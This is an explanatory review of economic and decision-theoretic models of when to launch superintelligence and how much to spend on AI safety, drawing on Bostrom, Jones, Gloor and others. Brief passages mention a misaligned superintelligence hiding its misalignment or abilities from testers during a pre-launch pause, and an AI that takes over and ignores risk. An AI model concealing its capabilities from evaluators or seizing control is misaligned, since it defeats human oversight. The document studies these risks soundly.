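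If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The general formula also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The threshold rises to 98.6 per cent if life afterwards is twice as good, and to 99.7 per cent if it is ten times as good.

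These very high figures depend on AI ending ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent with quality of life unchanged and 67 per cent with it doubled.

The 97 per cent threshold applies only when the alternative is never launching superintelligence, not when launch can be delayed. A patient who would accept a 97 per cent risk of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery should still wait a month if that would halve the risk. Bostrom treats the two-way choice as a simplification and spends most of the paper on timing, although he labels his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk".

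### Waiting for safer AI

Suppose safety research reduces the risk of annihilation by the same percentage every year. If the risk today is p₀, then after t years it is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt)

where r is the continuous rate that corresponds to the yearly percentage (about 0.105 for 10 per cent a year). A person's expected remaining years if the launch happens at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

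The first term is the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below this level, waiting does more harm than good.

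With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, P* is 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year cuts it by five percentage points but carries a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. Since she had only an even chance of surviving the launch anyway, that lowers her overall chance of survival by about 1.25 points, so she should wait. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Another year's wait would then add about two points to her chance of survival and take away about the same, so she should stop waiting.

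Both very fast and very slow progress shorten the wait. If research halves the risk every year, most of the risk is soon gone, and a 50 per cent risk justifies a delay of 3.9 years. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting lowers the risk so little that a person facing a 50 per cent risk should launch at once.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three things to the model. The first is a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third is diminishing marginal utility, which he calls a form of risk aversion. He gives a total of x discounted, quality-adjusted years a utility of

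u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

and sets the curvature γ at 0.26, so that utility rises with x to the power 0.74. That figure comes from health economics, where studies of how people value longer lives typically find a power between 0.65 and 0.85.

The table gives the best delay in each version of the model for several starting risks, with figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column includes the additions from the columns to its left.

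| Risk today | Yearly safety progress | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With curvature 0.26 | Risk at launch, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none | 5.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
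| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

Curvature in the utility function usually lengthens the best delay by between a few months and a few years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. Bostrom also tried a curvature of 0.15, which gives 7.7 years, and 0.35, which gives 9.0. His formula implies that the risk at launch falls only a little, from 24.7 per cent for a risk-neutral person to 20.6 per cent for a person with diminishing marginal utility.

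Discounting has a larger effect when progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 count as about 18. Under Bostrom's formulas, this alone cuts the now-or-never threshold from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good raises it to 72 per cent, and curvature then lowers it to 61 per cent. The model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk, as Bostrom's critics have noticed, but only before he adds discounting.

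### Why caution changes so little

In nearly every possible future in the simplest version of the model, a person either lives to see a successful launch and gains more than a thousand years, or dies, from an ordinary illness before the launch or from the launch itself. The years before the launch hardly matter in comparison. Bostrom writes that once life after the launch is attractive enough, the main concern is to maximise the chance of reaching it.

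When a gamble has only two outcomes, everyone who prefers the better one should want the highest possible chance of it, however cautious they are. This holds for people with diminishing marginal utility and for people who follow Buchak's rule, because a higher probability always has a higher R. A cautious person and a bold one will therefore choose nearly the same launch date. Delay is risky too, because it trades the risk of being killed by superintelligence for the risk of dying from other causes before launch.

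Discounting makes the gain from a successful launch smaller. With life twice as good, a successful launch is worth about 3.6 times as much as doing without superintelligence, so risk aversion can make more difference. But the curve Bostrom uses represents only mild risk aversion. He observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would refuse that bet too, but she would accept it if the chance of winning were above 60 per cent. Many people would surely refuse a 40 per cent chance of immediate death even if winning doubled their remaining life, and a curve that matched their choices would bend much more.

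Caution matters more in the choice between launching now and never launching, because never launching offers an average of 40 years without any gamble on AI. Applying Buchak's rule with R(x) = x² to the launch in the undiscounted model changes the condition to (1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40 and lowers the threshold from 97 to 83 per cent. A curvature of 0.26 lowers it only to 93 per cent. The figures for cautious choosers are not Bostrom's.

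### Adding an outcome worse than death

No outcome in Bostrom's model is worse than dying, because both quality weights are positive and a failed launch adds no further years. The utility function x^0.74 is also undefined for a life that is bad on balance, since a negative number has no real 0.74th power.

Yet the technology he describes also makes very bad lives possible, because medicine that can keep people healthy for 1,400 years can be used on prisoners too. A misaligned AI might keep humans alive because it had some use for them, or a dictator who controlled an aligned AI might keep his enemies alive to punish them.

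Bostrom also suggests that people could accept a higher probability of misaligned superintelligence than of annihilation, plausibly as high as 100 per cent, since misaligned AI might leave many people alive. This only strengthens his case for launching if the survivors live well. If half of humanity died and the rest lived the 40 more years they would have had anyway, average remaining life would fall to 20 years. If the survivors were miserable for centuries, their survival would be a reason not to launch.

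To see how much this matters, suppose that launching also carries a fixed 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the good ones are good. This is an illustration and not an estimate. The chance of the good outcome is then 0.95 − x, and a risk-neutral person should launch if

1,400 × (0.95 − x) − 1,400 × 0.05 > 40

which requires x to be below 87 per cent. For a person with R(x) = x², the condition is

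1,400 × [−1 + 0.95² + (0.95 − x)²] > 40

This requires x to be below 59 per cent.

| Chooser | Highest acceptable chance of annihilation, Bostrom's two outcomes | With a 5% chance of lasting misery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 97% | 87% |
| R(x) = x² | 83% | 59% |

The same 5 per cent chance lowers the threshold by 10 percentage points for the risk-neutral person and by 24 for the cautious one. If the bad years were ten times as bad as the good ones are good, the risk-neutral person would still accept up to a 42 per cent chance of annihilation, but the cautious one would refuse to launch even if annihilation were impossible.

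Caution about misery affects when to launch much less than whether to launch, provided that safety research reduces the chance of misery as quickly as the chance of annihilation. Suppose the chance of annihilation starts at 50 per cent and the chance of misery at 5 per cent, and research reduces both by 10 per cent a year. In the undiscounted model, including misery raises the best delay for a risk-neutral person from 9.4 years to 11.1. Using R(x) = x² adds only about another five months, if we ignore the few years people live before the launch.

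### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow again once they have made the easiest improvements.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause after the system arrives is 9.4 months. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 per cent.

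Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up development as well. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best plan is to build the system immediately instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch comes five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 per cent instead of 20. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes after the system is built, unlike Anthropic's delay in 2026, which came before the company trained its next model.

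The advice to hurry depends on an assumed burst of progress at the end. Haggstrom argues against Amodei in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its abilities, and this objection also applies here. Researchers could then study the finished system for a year and learn much less than Bostrom expects. If the burst never came, the years of ordinary research that developers had skipped would have been more valuable.

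Developers can also use tests to decide whether to end a pause. In Bostrom's simplest version, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests identify extremely risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the average risk rises slightly. Bostrom concludes that developers need a policy that responds to evidence more than they need a launch date, and that the policy will work only if they are willing to act on a failed test.

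A pause could also go wrong. It might move development to less scrupulous groups or secret military projects, or politicians might keep extending it until it became permanent. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its own lead on safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. These dangers would make caution harder to justify under the break-even rule, but the timing model leaves them out.

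### The old, the young and the date of the launch

Unlike a patient's decision about her own heart, launching a superintelligence would affect everyone at once. Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor would lose less if a launch failed, and they have less time to wait for a safer one.

The undiscounted formula shows how large the conflict could be. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Someone with five years left should want to launch immediately, as they would at any risk below about 65 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7 years, when the risk will be about 13 per cent and the first person will probably be dead.

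Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, favours an earlier launch because the old and the sick are among the worst off. Giving extra weight to worse-off people can therefore have the opposite effect to giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, which usually delays the launch in his model. This complicates Buchak's suggestion that taking risks for others and distributing benefits between them are closely connected.

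Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if a life of about 70 years were enough. On this "full cup" view, dying young is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little, which is a very steep form of diminishing marginal utility. Most of the 1,400 years would then be worth almost nothing, while a failed launch would still deprive the young of decades of life.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the frailty and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for perfect health during the rest of it. Over two-thirds would part with no more than a month. Their answers show how much many old people value staying alive, even in poor health, but not how much anyone would value living past 800.

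A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. If the death rate before the launch fell to the low rate Bostrom expects afterwards, the best pause in the scenario above, with a 50 per cent risk today, would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Someone who thinks ordinary medicine may soon slow ageing therefore has a reason to accept a longer pause.

### Leaving out future generations

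Eight billion people living 1,400 years each would live about 10¹³ years in total. On a view that counts everyone who might ever live, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of Pettigrew's long happy future is worth as much as all those years.

If the aim is for humanity to reach a long good future, the formula has to replace the risk of ordinary death with the chance that something other than AI ends humanity. If that chance is, for illustration, one in a thousand a year, it is best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, this takes 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from this perspective if they reduce existential risk.

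Counting future people therefore changes the launch date far more than Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion does. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared the person-affecting analysis to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing others to do it. The critic added that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

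Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. He replied to the critic that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might live over the coming ages. The critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

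The critic is right about this, even if only existing people count. Many living people want their children and grandchildren to have descendants, or simply want the world to continue. When the other commenter raised preferences like these, Bostrom replied that the paper does consider people's concern for their children, and that concern for their parents has the opposite effect. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. But living people have that wish, so a full account of what is good for them may have to include it.

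### Choosing for everyone

Haggstrom objects that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but launching on that basis would be paternalism. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

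An online commenter argued that the surgery comparison hides this problem, because a social planner makes the decision for the patient. Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of an operation can inform the patient's choice without taking it away from her. Similarly, he said, people can study when superintelligence would best serve various interests without settling who should decide. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful to ask how different groups might influence it.

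That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still has a problem, because a patient can refuse an operation even if it would raise her life expectancy, while nobody could opt out of a launch.

Haggstrom also worries about what policymakers will do with the results. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the recklessness of his conclusions by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up, he admitted this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying "on message".

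In the PDF of the working paper, labelled version 1.0, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the text he posted online he calls this only "plausible". He had planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that for later to keep the paper from growing even longer, and warned that it might never get done.

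## Economic growth with a yearly chance of extinction: Jones's model

The patient in Bostrom's example gambles for more years of life, but much of what people hope to get from AI is more income, which is worth less than extra years to someone who is already comfortable. The Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much this matters in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a planner who can run a technology that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everyone, and asks when the planner should switch it off. The figures below come from this working paper rather than the version a journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

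While the technology runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a constant yearly chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Survivors then keep that level of consumption forever. Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as if they came at once, so the planner is really choosing the size of a single gamble. The planner maximises

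EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and u is the utility of a year at a given level of consumption. Extinction counts as zero.

### When to switch it off

Running the technology for one more year raises consumption by a proportion g. If u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption, the gain is g × u′(c)c. The extra year also puts the whole of u(c) at risk, with probability δ. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

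g × u′(c)c = δ × u(c), or u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

The left side of the second equation, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

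Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10 per cent, five times the American average over the past 150 years, and the yearly chance of extinction, δ, at 1 per cent, a figure he says is completely made up. With a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, the first year of running the technology brings an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 per cent. The planner should therefore start running it, and stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

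How soon that happens depends on the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

This is Bostrom's curve for years of life, applied to consumption, with γ again as the curvature and a constant ū added. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones chooses it for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six times today's annual consumption.

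With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is ū − 1/c and the value of a year of life is ūc − 1. For this value to equal 6 today, ū must be 7. The planner stops when 7c − 1 = 10, so c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption growing at 10 per cent a year reaches that level in 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4 per cent.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Running time | Total risk of extinction |
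|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 years | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature. Curvature affects only when the planner stops.

A safer technology can also lead to more total risk. With γ = 1 and a yearly risk of half a per cent, a planner who follows the same rule would continue for 140 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 50 per cent.

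### Why curvature matters so much

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, so a planner with this utility function would not accept an immediate extinction risk above one in seven to get it. With γ = 3, utility stays below 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is one in thirteen.

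With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit. Consumption 55 times today's gives a utility of 10, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is better than a guaranteed 6.

The results change steeply between these values, but without a sudden jump. Applying Jones's rule to values he didn't try gives 22 years and a 20 per cent risk for γ = 1.1, and 8 years and an 8 per cent risk for γ = 1.5. Below 1, the results become absurd. With γ = 0.7, utility grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks, so the planner never switches the technology off, even though this makes extinction certain.

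People with the same preferences but different incomes would also disagree. With γ = 2, everyone wants to stop at the same level of consumption, 57 per cent above the American average. Someone who consumes half the average would run the technology for 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk of extinction, while someone already above the stopping level would never start. Jones notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to take such gambles.

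### If AI also lowers mortality

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when the planner adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, which economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

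| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious planner, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. The planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 per cent to 1.5 and makes the future worth a third more. A three-quarters chance of that better future is as good as the certainty of the present one, so the lower death rate alone justifies an extinction risk of about 25 per cent, before counting any extra consumption. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, which is also why Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

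The large figures depend on the assumption that only AI can bring these medical gains. If ordinary research would halve the death rate anyway, the planner with γ = 2 should again refuse any risk above about 4 per cent.

### Paying for safety

The planner in Jones's model can only run the technology or stop it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

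In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 per cent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only the lives of people now alive. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

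Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how well spending reduces it and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1 per cent, no spending would be worthwhile. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact number but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

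The planner's spending falls only slightly as the curvature of the utility function rises. Jones uses a curvature of 2. His formula gives about 18 per cent of GDP with a curvature of 1 and about 14 per cent with 3. The value of life is fixed at $10 million in every case, and curvature only affects how much utility is lost by giving up some of today's consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add safety spending to a model of long-run growth. Technology sets the highest possible consumption, A, and society chooses what share of it, x, to consume. The yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

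A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

If society always consumed the same share, risk would rise as technology advanced. But if it kept the level of its consumption constant, it would get steadily safer, because β is greater than α. As in Jones's model, people value extra consumption less and survival more as they become richer, so they give up a growing share for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk can rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". If utility curves sharply enough, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

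If risk depends on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the dangerous period, which can reverse Jones's dilemma. A stage with a yearly risk of 1 per cent carries a total risk of 39 per cent if it lasts 50 years but 22 per cent if it lasts 25. Stopping growth during that stage would be the worst choice, since the yearly risk would continue forever.

The argument applies to growth in all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while only the dangerous technologies speed up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Rapid progress in AI looks more like that example than like balanced growth. The argument also depends on who controls the spending, because an AI that had taken over and ignored the risk would not buy more safety as the economy grew.

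Some of the danger may also come from each new advance, however quickly it arrives. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes between the risk from each month a powerful AI is in use and the risk from each step to a stronger one. Slowing down increases the first risk by adding months, and it doesn't reduce the second unless developers use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A company could instead devote all its computing power to safety research at first, then follow the original development schedule, starting later. Computing power would have grown by then, so development would need a smaller share of it and safety research could continue alongside.

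If the delay is limited to twelve months, this plan leaves an 8 per cent risk, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Both figures depend on the assumption that safety research is just productive enough for the company to meet the deadline and keep monthly risk below a ceiling. If the research is much less productive, no plan can do both. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers only as separate figures, so a government can compare policies without deciding how much risk of extinction a given amount of consumption is worth.

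### Using ordinary incomes to judge extinction

Economists usually estimate curvature from choices about work and saving. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that nobody knows whether people's wish to keep their consumption steady over time is related to their willingness to risk extinction. Like Jones, they still use the first to model the second, but they advise treating the results with caution.

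Their results show how much else a curvature figure can imply. They compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year without advanced AI to much faster growth with an immediate risk of extinction. The table uses their case with 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. The second column gives their results, and the others are calculated from their model.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
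|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner's text gives the figure for a curvature of 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results are consistent with present consumption about 47,000 times higher. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth 47,000 years of consumption, and nobody behaves as if that were true. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, their planner would still be cautious but would accept a risk thousands of times higher. So the near-total refusal of risk in their table comes mostly from the value they give to being alive, and much less from curvature itself.

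The other problem is extending the curve to incomes nobody has ever had, which affects Jones's bold planner more than his cautious ones. With γ = 2, the planner stops when consumption is 57 per cent above the American average, a level many people already have. With γ = 1, the planner continues until the average person consumes 55 times as much, and no one has studied how much people value consumption that high.

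The results for a singularity depend entirely on the shape of the utility curve at very high consumption. Suppose utility follows γ = 2 up to ten times today's consumption and rises with the logarithm after that. This curve is identical to the original over nearly all the incomes economists have studied. Yet the planner would now accept a 25 per cent risk, instead of 14 per cent, for an immediate millionfold rise in consumption. The planner would accept any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Existing estimates of the curve also come from a world in which no amount of money buys a second century of life. If wealth could buy that, the value of extra wealth would fall much more slowly as people grew richer.

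A good estimate of the average person's risk aversion might not apply to the people who decide. Growiec and Prettner expect those people to be a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones also wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk-averse.

### Risk weights, misery and future people

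Jones's planner weights extinction by its probability, whatever the value of γ. Under Buchak's rule with R(x) = xᵏ, the weight on survival becomes e^(−kδT), so the planner acts as if the yearly risk were k times as high. With k = 1.5, even the planner with γ = 1 stops after less than seven years, at a total risk of about 6 per cent instead of 33. With k above 1.67, no planner starts. Changing γ alone cannot produce that refusal, because every planner in Jones's model begins with the same value of life.

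Extinction is the only disaster in the model. Growiec and Prettner also count the permanent loss of human control as doom, but they give it the same value as extinction, zero. Suppose that one catastrophe in ten leaves people alive in lasting misery, ten times as bad as life today is good. The average catastrophe is then worth −6, so each year of running the technology puts 12 units at risk instead of 6. The expected loss outweighs the 10 per cent gain in consumption, and no planner starts. If the misery is only as bad as life today is good, the planner with γ = 1 still runs the technology for 34 years. Leaving out outcomes other than extinction can also make the model too cautious. If every catastrophe left people with lives half as good as today's, the same planner would continue for 70 years.

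Future people enter the first model through N and ρ, which cancel out, so a planner who cares about the next decade stops using the technology at the same time as one who cares about the next billion years. This is because Jones assumes that consumption stays constant forever once the technology stops. If ordinary growth continued without AI, AI would only make people rich sooner, and a patient planner would have less to gain from taking the risk. In the second model, ordinary growth continues, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, provided AI has no effect on mortality.

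If AI halves the death rate, patience has the opposite effect. With γ = 2, discounting the future much less raises the highest acceptable risk for a singularity from 30 to 91 per cent. This assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, which justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent. The effect remains, but much of the 91 per cent came from faster population growth.

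Heavier discounting can make even certain extinction acceptable. In the case with 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner with a curvature of 1.5 would choose AI that was sure to kill everyone, as long as extinction was at least 196 years away. A delay of 42 years would be enough for a planner with a curvature of 1. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the planner with a curvature of 1.5 would require a delay of more than 3,500 years.

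Jones's planner is also indifferent between killing a tenth of the population for certain and taking a one in ten chance of killing everyone, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse. They would accept less risk than his tables allow. One reason to think extinction is worse, given by Growiec and Prettner, is that others can still have children after an individual dies, but nobody can replace the species.

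## Designing AI so that failure does not cause vast suffering

In Bostrom's and Jones's models, people can make AI safer only by making catastrophe less likely. A few researchers who give priority to preventing suffering want developers to also design AI so that a failure would not cause vast suffering, much as lift engineers fit brakes that stop the fall if the cable snaps.

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) calls such precautions "fail-safe" measures. They reduce the suffering an AI would cause if humans lost control of it, whether or not they make losing control less likely. Lukas Gloor wrote the paper for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and he credits the central idea to Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering. The first edition's subtitle suggested that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention",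 which a later edition softened to "in favor of" them.

Gloor lists four things that must go right for AI to produce a utopia. The right people must build the first superintelligence, work out how to give it values, describe good values correctly and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time. Some failures would leave the universe empty, while others would fill it with misery. Someone who mainly fears misery can work on preventing the failures that lead to it without getting everything else right.

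### How AI could cause suffering

An AI could do exactly what its makers want and still cause suffering. Gloor imagines religious fundamentalists who build one to punish sinners. He also imagines a well-meaning project that gives every living person, including those who enjoy cruelty, a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions. The makers might also not care about animals or digital minds. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that an AI aligned with today's values could make today's moral blind spots permanent.

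Even a well-meant goal can be dangerous if an AI pursues it single-mindedly. An AI that maximises happiness might allow a lot of suffering in the machinery that produces it. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to compromise with people who focus on reducing suffering might avoid most of this suffering while giving up no more than, say, 15 per cent of the happiness.

An AI could also come close to sharing human values but get something important wrong. Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss and gives two simplified examples. In one, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands what makes a mind happy, and the creatures suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the other, an error puts a minus sign in front of the AI's otherwise perfect description of human values, so it makes the universe as bad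 as possible by human standards.

An AI indifferent to human values would have no reason to be cruel or to avoid causing suffering. It might use huge numbers of programs as workers or scientists, some of which could suffer. It might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn how common aliens are and what they want, or go to war with AIs from other civilisations. Nobody knows whether programs can suffer. Evolution has produced many minds that can, which Gloor takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind include this ability. Barnett has argued that such a world might also contain a lot of happiness.

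Any suffering an indifferent AI caused would be a side effect of its work, and Gloor thinks an easily satisfied AI might cause more of it than an ambitious one. A paperclip maximiser has few resources to spare for simulations, which might contain suffering, and paperclips can't suffer. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip could spend a galaxy's resources simulating possible threats to it. He adds that this second AI might be easier to compromise with, and might agree to use its spare resources on other AIs' projects.

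### Ways to make failure less terrible

Gloor proposes giving an AI system an ambitious main goal and a simpler, more modest backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Researchers could also test early systems with easily programmed goals that would do little harm if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Safety researchers could concentrate on the type of AI whose failure would be worst, provided that their work did not speed up its development.

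A backup goal helps only if the safety checks work. An AI with a definition of happiness so wrong that it would create billions of miserable minds might pass a check that relied on the same definition. Gloor also wrote before language models became the main route to advanced AI. Developers train a language model instead of writing a goal into it, so there is no obvious place to put a second goal.

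### Could partial success be worse than complete failure?

During the 2016 American presidential election, an aide to Hillary Clinton meant to describe a fraudulent email as "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and attackers got into her campaign chairman's account. Tomasik points out that this nearly correct reply was disastrous, while a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

He thinks alignment research could have the same problem. If nobody did any, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with people, and the risk of a near miss would be almost zero. Perfect research would also prevent a near miss. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

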